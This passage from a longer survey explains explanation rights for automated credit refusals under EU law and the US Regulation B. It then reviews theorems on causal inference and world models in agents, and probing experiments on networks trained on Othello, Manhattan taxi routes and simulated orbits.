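The first four rows therefore apply in December 2026. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 86, and the European Commission does not mark it as amended, so it appears to have applied since August.

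But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The regulation also changed Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Every system now in use was on the market before then. Read literally, this means that nobody can yet rely on Article 86, and that a bank could avoid it for as long as it does not significantly change the design of its present scoring system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the regulation's preamble describes it mainly as a way to give providers more time. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on these rules.

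### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must include every principal reason, although the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

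The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. If the age of her car was a real reason, the lender must state it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The law requires much less than the chain of reasons that Lenat and Marcus want.

The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole. The two methods can produce different reasons, as the invented scores below show, using a pass mark of 100.

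| Invented scores | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 70 | 102 | 132 |

Her largest shortfall is in payment history (15 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and in length of residence (29 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, and the lender may choose either method. With only three factors, the lender could list them all. If its model used hundreds, it would leave most of them off the notice, and the method could determine which ones she hears about.

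The regulator's guidance on AI has changed even though the duty has not. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the bureau held that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complex to explain. The bureau issued a second circular in 2023. ICBA, a trade association of community banks, reports in *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023) that lenders could no longer rely on the bureau's sample checklist if it did not reflect the actual reason for a refusal.

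The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* reports that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice, and that its new policy was generally not to issue guidance. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a Circular 2026-03, but that number may be an error for the withdrawn 2022-03. Regulation B changed in July 2026, though the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not refusal notices.

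*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a complaint by the advocacy group Better Markets that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address unexplained refusals. Colorado is going further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

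### Faithfulness, causes and what the applicant could change

The GDPR and the American rule require a faithful explanation, as the phrases "actually applied" and "actually considered" show, so a merely plausible one would not satisfy them. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting, for example, sounds reasonable but apparently does not match the decision. The rules do not require a complete explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's doubt that a simple explanation can be faithful for every input is also less of an obstacle here, because each applicant needs an explanation that is faithful only for her own case.

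*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the aggregate weights, which describe the model in general. The Court of Justice seems to require more, because its wording covers the result as well as the mechanism. Article 86 may require less. A bank could perhaps satisfy it by telling an applicant that a program gave her 40 points out of 100 and that the bank's staff refuse anyone below 50, without explaining how the program arrived at 40.

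Applicants will rarely know whether an explanation is faithful. CK had reason to be suspicious only because the score she received contradicted the refusal. A lender that uses a neural network may not know either, since the network's output does not split into points per factor like those in the table. The lender would need to use a post hoc explanation method and test whether its results are faithful.

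A counterfactual explanation avoids part of this problem by describing what would have led to a different result. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose model score f(x) is at least t, where x stands for the facts about a person. For a refused applicant, the lender looks for an altered set of facts x′, usually as close as possible to x, for which f(x′) ≥ t. The Court of Justice indicated that the Vienna court could find an explanation of this kind sufficient, in which the company would tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result.

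A lender can check a statement of this kind exactly, even for a neural network, by running the same program again with different inputs, as long as it has kept the version that made the decision. This isn't possible in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient both ways. The statement also reveals much less of a secret formula than publishing the formula would.

But there are usually many such statements. The applicant in the table is 30 points short. If ten years at one address would earn her 40 points for residence instead of 5, she would have passed had she lived there that long. She would also have passed with 15 more points each for payment history and debt. The lender can choose which of these statements to send her, and she may never learn of the other.

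These statements give causes of the decision, which need not be causes of repayment. Long residence may correlate with reliable payment only because people with steady incomes move less often, much as asthma correlated with survival because patients with asthma received intensive care. Neither the European articles nor the American rule requires a lender to show that the factors it uses affect whether people repay.

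A counterfactual explanation isn't necessarily good advice either. The scoring program can be rerun with one fact changed and the rest held fixed, but an applicant often can't change one fact about herself without changing others. If she moves to a better-paid job with a new employer, her income rises but her time with her employer drops to zero, and her score might fall. To advise her properly, the lender would have to predict the effects of an intervention such as changing jobs, which takes a causal model of her circumstances as well as access to the scoring program.

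The Court of Justice did not ask for advice of this kind, because it based the right on people's need to contest decisions. A fact that the applicant cannot change may be the most useful one for that purpose. The expert's examples of data used in CK's score included her date of birth and sex. If she learned that she would have passed had she been a man, she could not use this in her next application, but she would have strong grounds for challenging the refusal.

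## What has been proved about agents and world models

A lender has to predict the effect of an action to tell a refused applicant whether a new job would help her. An agent faces the same problem at every step. Mathematical results show that a system cannot learn such effects from observation alone, however much it observes, and that an agent that performs well enough must have learned them.

### Identical observations, different effects

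Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which makes precise Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which consist of a rule for computing each observable variable from other variables and hidden background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces a rule with a constant. For example, "doctors treat patients with high blood pressure" becomes "doctors treat everyone".

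The table shows two small models from the chapter. In both, a hospital's records divide patients into four groups of equal size, and treated and untreated patients recover equally often.

| What the records show (25% of patients each) | If treated, model A | If treated, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | Recovers | Recovers |
| Treated, did not recover | Does not recover | Does not recover |
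| Untreated, recovered | Recovers | Recovers |
| Untreated, did not recover | Does not recover | Recovers |
| Recovery rate if the hospital treats everyone | 50% | 75% |

The records fit two models equally well. In model A, the treatment does nothing. In model B, it would cure a quarter of all patients, but the hidden factors that make it work for them also keep them from getting it.

Records can even be misleading about the direction of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives another example, in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps only the quarter of patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. It looked helpful in the records because doctors mostly prescribed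 it for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients had.

The theorem shows that such cases are the rule. For almost any structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but different effects of some intervention. Similarly, the effects of interventions almost never determine all counterfactuals. "Almost" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

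In the asthma example, a trial narrowed the counterfactual probability to between 26% and 32%, but a trial can also fail to narrow it at all. Suppose half of the treated patients recover and half die, and the same is true of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have recovered without it in the second.

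Inference in the other direction always works. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that counterfactuals determine the effects of interventions, and that observing is the special case of intervening on nothing.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information observations can leave out. In one family of models with n variables, a fixed-length description can be enough to answer every observational question, but describing the answers to questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². The paper offers this as one reason that training a system to predict observations does not necessarily make it good at predicting the effects of interventions, at least in the worst case.

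Experiments or causal assumptions can supply the causal information that passive records of events lack. Researchers often state such assumptions as a causal diagram, in which a missing arrow from one variable to another means that the first has no direct effect on the second. The theorem implies that language models cannot learn about causes from passive records alone, but it does not rule out their learning about causes from training text, which also contains reports of experiments and people's causal conclusions.

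### Brooks's case against internal models

An agent might not need a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot can check for obstacles by looking, instead of consulting a stored map that may be out of date. Richens, Abel and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), summarise his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perceiving and acting, without explicit representations of the world. They grant that later work has largely supported this view, since "model-free" agents, whose designers build in no model of the environment, now handle a wide range of tasks.

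The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, seemed to contradict Brooks. But it proves much less than its famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's rule of action counts as a "model" in the theorem even if the rule is to do the same thing in every situation.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

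*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the stronger claim that an agent must have learned a causal model if it copes with enough distribution shifts. The agent gets some information, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its "regret" is how far its expected payoff falls below the best possible one. The shifts are interventions on variables in the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, or random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

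An invented example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a causal effect. The agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins a point if it is right. It learns that the hospital will treat the patient with probability q, and that otherwise a complication will rule out recovery. The chance of recovery is then q × P(recovery | do(treatment)). If model B from the table is true, this is 0.75q, so the agent should bet on recovery when q exceeds two thirds. If model A is true, the chance is 0.5q, and betting on recovery is never the better choice. Someone who watches an agent that always bets well can therefore tell which model is true, which they could not do from the hospital's records.

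The proof applies the same idea to every variable that influences the payoff, including those the agent never observes. As the mixture of interventions gradually changes, the best decision switches at certain points. For almost all environments, these points determine the whole causal diagram and all its probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, they determine only an approximation. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, measuring how errors in the recovered diagram and probabilities changed with the regret.

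They also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts. Adapting to the shifts therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't experiment on them to learn what has changed, so she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Similarly, a program that advised on pneumonia admissions would have to represent the effect of intensive care on asthma patients if its advice were to stay close to the best possible under every change in hospital care.

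Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this result limits what training can achieve. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, and no sound assumption rules out the wrong ones, no learning method can guarantee an agent that adapts to all the shifts, however good the algorithm or large the network.

The theorems, though, apply only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in their environment, and few real systems need to. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer interventions must have learned part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish which part. The theorems also exclude decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, as most agents' decisions do. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such decisions, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites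 a later paper whose title describes this extension.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues is about agents whose actions do affect their environment. It covers new goals in the same environment, whereas the 2024 theorem covered new conditions.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P, called a transition probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model, in the stronger sense used here, is a set of estimates P̂ of all the transition probabilities.

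A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, called subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

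The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, if the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

In the proof, a tester extracts transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and the tester does not know this figure.

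1. The tester gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can flash a green light and then push the door 50 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can flash a red light and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.
2. The robot cannot influence the door, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative. If k = 14, the door will open at most 14 times with a probability of 45%, so the robot should flash red. If k = 15, the probability of at most 15 openings is 57%, so it should flash green.
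3. The tester repeats the question with different values of k, finds that the robot switches at 15, and estimates the probability as 15/50, or 30%.

The test uses only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to push the door. The robot also does not have to be perfect. With δ = 0.1, it may choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative's chance is at least 90% of the other's. That is not the case at 14 or 15, so the switch has to come in the same place. With δ = 0.3, the switch could come at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate would be between 28% and 32%.

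### How accurate the model has to be

For any transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push takes two subgoals (getting to the door to push it, and seeing the result) and the light adds one more, so fifty pushes correspond to a depth of 101. The table gives the bound for a few cases.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
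|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |
| 2,221 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When an outcome has a 50% chance, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 101 must model that probability to within about 0.075. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs about the same accuracy if it does so on goals ten times as deep, so even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

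The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Such an outcome has a 95% chance of never occurring in 50 attempts, so a competent agent would bet on "at most zero" straight away, and the tester would estimate its probability as zero. An agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand risk of injuring someone as no risk and still meet every condition of the theorem. If it took the risky action 1,000 times, the chance of at least one injury would be 63%. The error bound falls to 0.001 only at a depth of about 2,200.

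Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked. With goals based on up to 50 attempts, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

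These agents, however, already planned with an explicit model of the environment. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that a tester can recover one from an agent's choices alone, but it is not evidence that model-free agents acquire one.

The recovered model also contains less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem requires. Suppose an agent treats a patient who may have an infection, a fever, or both. The agent could know exactly how likely each combination is tomorrow after each possible treatment, without knowing whether the infection causes the fever or the fever causes the infection. That is enough to pursue any goal with those treatments, but it may not be enough if conditions change, for example if another doctor gives the patient a drug that only lowers fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge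 than pursuing new goals.

### Agents that optimise only the next step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot can open a door by pushing one of two buttons once. It only has to know which button is more likely to work, and the better button is the same whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. So even if an agent chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, its choices place no limit on what any one transition probability could be.

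Such an agent may still have a model, but the theorem shows that its success is no evidence of one. A high test score on one-step tasks therefore reveals little about whether a system could foresee the results of a long plan.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Few real agents satisfy both assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that violate them.

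A randomised agent could flip a coin to choose between green and red without learning anything about the door. The two alternatives' chances add up to 100%, so the coin gives the agent a 50% chance of success, which is always at least half of the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below one half, and under that assumption the agent's choices again reveal the transition probabilities. The bound is looser than for an agent that does not randomise. For 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

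Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most 14 openings" covers a huge number of alternatives, one for every possible order of successes and failures. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens r times in a row or stays shut s times in a row". For agents that do not randomise, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

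The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can wander at random until it happens to push the door. It only has to work out which light to flash, and for that it needs the transition probability. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. Real users care about time and usually want an agent that can tell when it has finished, so this version of the theorem seems to have little relevance to practical systems.

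*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead describes goals in terms of observations. An agent's success is then no longer enough to infer the true transition probabilities, since different hidden workings can produce the same observable behaviour. But the agent must still have a memory that distinguishes situations in which the same actions would lead to different observations. For example, if two corridors look alike but only one leads to a charger, a robot that reliably predicts where a left turn will take it must retain some information about which corridor it entered.

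Nayebi mainly criticizes the earlier theorems for requiring competence on every goal in a set. For fully visible environments, he instead requires low average regret, which is easier to measure and allows an agent to fail badly at some goals. This gives a weaker guarantee, because his bound on the average error includes a term that is larger than the average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get longer. In an environment with 20 states, guessing zero for every transition probability would give an average error of only 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each action add up to 1. The bound is therefore useful there only if the average regret is below 5%.

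He also proves that the recovered model covers the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals. Even an agent that is perfect at all the test goals may not have learned enough to determine what would have happened at a particular step if it had acted differently. Explanations of individual events often depend on that knowledge, as with the patient who died after treatment.

### From encoded information to a usable model

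All these theorems show that information about the environment can be recovered from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that their results do not establish whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal, and by their definition the table would contain a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would presumably disagree, because they do not count a stored table of tic-tac-toe games as a model of the game.

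Brooks's position is therefore still partly defensible. The theorems don't show that an agent needs an explicit representation, and they require nothing of a robot with a few short-term tasks. They do count against the idea that a general agent could avoid learning how its environment works. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, but this doesn't rule out model-free training. An agent trained without an explicit model could still meet the theorem's conditions, which would imply that it had acquired the information about its environment anyway.

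Recovering information from an agent is also different from getting a readable explanation. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Their test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so asking up to 50 questions about each could take 100,000 questions. A smarter search would need far fewer, but the number of states grows very quickly in realistic settings, where 30 yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion. The tester must also be able to describe the states in advance. Even a complete extraction would give only the probabilities in the environment, which do not explain why the agent chose a particular action.

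The larger difficulty for anyone deciding whether to rely on a system is that the theorems start from the premise that an agent is competent and conclude that it has a world model. To apply them to a medical agent, a hospital would first have to establish that the agent comes close to the best possible results on a wide range of long tasks, which is most of what the hospital wanted to know. Richens and colleagues say a realistic agent may be excellent at some goals of a given depth and fail completely at others. They add that where nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, no agent can have a performance guarantee of this kind for long tasks.

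The theorems may be more useful in reverse. If a tester extracts transition probabilities from an agent and finds errors larger than the bound allows, the agent must fall short of the assumed success rate on at least one of the goals, even if it has done well in every ordinary test. Researchers have similarly found that trained networks can score highly on a task while representing its rules incorrectly.

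## Experiments on networks trained in worlds with known rules

The networks in these experiments learned about a small world, such as a board game or a street map, only from sequences like lists of moves. Most of the experiments test for a world model in the weaker sense, a representation of the current state, but some also test whether the network has learned which state each action leads to.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

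In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the moves before it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or any information about the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training.

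Memorised games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of those moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, so most of the information had to come from what Othello-GPT had learned. But these probes were small neural networks, which might have computed part of the board state themselves, and simpler linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time.

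Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Linear probes trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

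Li and colleagues edited this board to test whether the network used it. They adjusted the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these results as good evidence that the network relies on its board, because changing the board changes the predicted moves systematically and predictably.

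The network's internal board explains only part of what it does. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the correct board and which first contained the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Edits to the internal board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

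### Readable information and used information

The edits were necessary because a successful probe shows only that information is present. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a network's activity can contain information that later layers never use, for example because it is left over from earlier processing.

Researchers can test whether a network uses information by changing it, as with Othello-GPT, or by removing it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a language model's internal activity and measures how much worse the model then does at its main task. If performance doesn't drop, the model was probably not using the property, even if a probe could easily read it.

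A failed probe is not conclusive either, as the search for black and white discs showed. A network may also divide up its world unexpectedly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku solutions represented the groups of cells that the rules apply to, whereas earlier studies of board games found a separate representation of each square. Edits confirmed that the network used these groups.

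### Why correct next steps prove little

A network can almost always make legal moves without knowing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect-4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. In the paper's version, the game continues until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column.

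Suppose the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Each column can contain from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of possible boards, and every move on those boards is legal. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, would therefore get a nearly perfect score on a test of whether its next move is legal.

Two different boards can also allow the same next moves. If a column has three free spaces on one board and four on the other, the difference matters only when someone tries to drop a fourth disc into it. A tester therefore has to look at sequences of moves, and Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that do.

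The compression test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network that has learned the state should accept the same continuations after both. The tester generates 30 continuations after one sequence, and the network fails for that pair if it gives any step in them a probability below 1% after the other sequence.

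The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one but not the other. The test measures what share of these continuations the network accepts only after the correct sequence. It also measures how many of the distinctions the network makes between the two states are real.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the turns, such as "N, NE, E". One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. The network trained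 on the shortest routes had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But the networks differed clearly on the new tests and on a detour test, in which the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones and counted how often it still completed a valid route.

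| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with simulated traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of real differences recognised | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
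| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

With a detour at one turn in a hundred, the network trained on the shortest routes failed on almost a third of journeys, whereas a driver who knew the city would barely notice so few detours. This weakness was not apparent from the network's normal performance.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a check, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network had an incoherent map and was not just making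 occasional mistakes.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, one turn from its destination, and checked whether the network chose the correct turn from there. For 94% of intersections, it did so in more than half of the trials.

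The network had also learned how streets connect the intersections, which comes closer to a world model in the stronger sense. The researchers inserted the representation of an intersection and then gave the network a turn as input. For 77% of the streets tested, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. Without this information, it still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

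The network's mistakes came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can mask it. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This almost never happened in training, where rides typically started nine moves from the destination, but half of the rides used to draw the map needed 32 or more.

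Beckmann and colleagues argue that the compression test picks up the same problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct intersection after both routes. The network went wrong later, during the continuations. When they moved the destinations further away and left the original routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. When they instead strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout, the score on the original test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

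This reply is convincing for the random-walk network. The check by Vafa and colleagues assumed that ordinary slips would be random, but this network's slips are concentrated in long rides and confuse particular intersections with each other, which could produce a much stranger map than random slips would. The reply is not convincing for the other two networks. When Beckmann and colleagues tried to change the taxi's location in the network trained on the shortest routes, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for only 15% of intersections.

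A network can give a passenger bad directions whether or not it has a good map of the city. The difference matters to an engineer because a network with a good map may need only more training on long rides, while one without it has to learn the city's layout.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions and fail when someone asks it a different question about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, take their example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

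F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with ellipses.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, but its force predictions were poor. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and positions.

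To find out what rule the network was following, researchers trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the results. The formulas were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the correct law from the same kind of data.

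This experiment is an example of what the researchers call an inductive bias test. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to generalise in one way when the examples would allow several. The tester invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, trains the network briefly on each one and checks its answers for new inputs. The network should give two inputs the same answer in every task if they lead to the same state, and often different answers if they lead to different states.

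On Othello, a network trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against the untrained network's 0.84. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one.

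These results can be consistent with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, although the two seem to conflict. The edits show that a network uses its internal board to predict moves, the task it was trained for, while the inductive bias test shows that the network does not necessarily build on that board when it learns something new. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. The grouping was even useful there, since a taxi that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn.

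### How Newton's forces appeared

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in the design of the orbit experiment.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the original network represented neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the network only partly learned which intervals were close together, and that its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud. This matters because a network has to be able to measure distance to work out a force that depends on it.

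They gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors grow as the network fed its own predictions back in, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With suitable settings, it then predicted orbits better than a network that used symbols.

It still had not learned Newton's law. When the network could look back at 100 earlier positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). It had apparently become a follower of Kepler, fitting a curve to the whole path and extending it. The researchers then limited it to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's mechanics needs over a short time step Δt:

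next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt².

Two positions show how fast the planet is moving, but they are not enough to fit an ellipse easily. The network now represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The experiment shows that the original failure was not inevitable for this kind of network. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and someone studying an unknown law would not know what to choose. Their world was also simpler, with one planet in each system and the same strength of gravity everywhere, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that the force can be read from the network, not that the network uses it.

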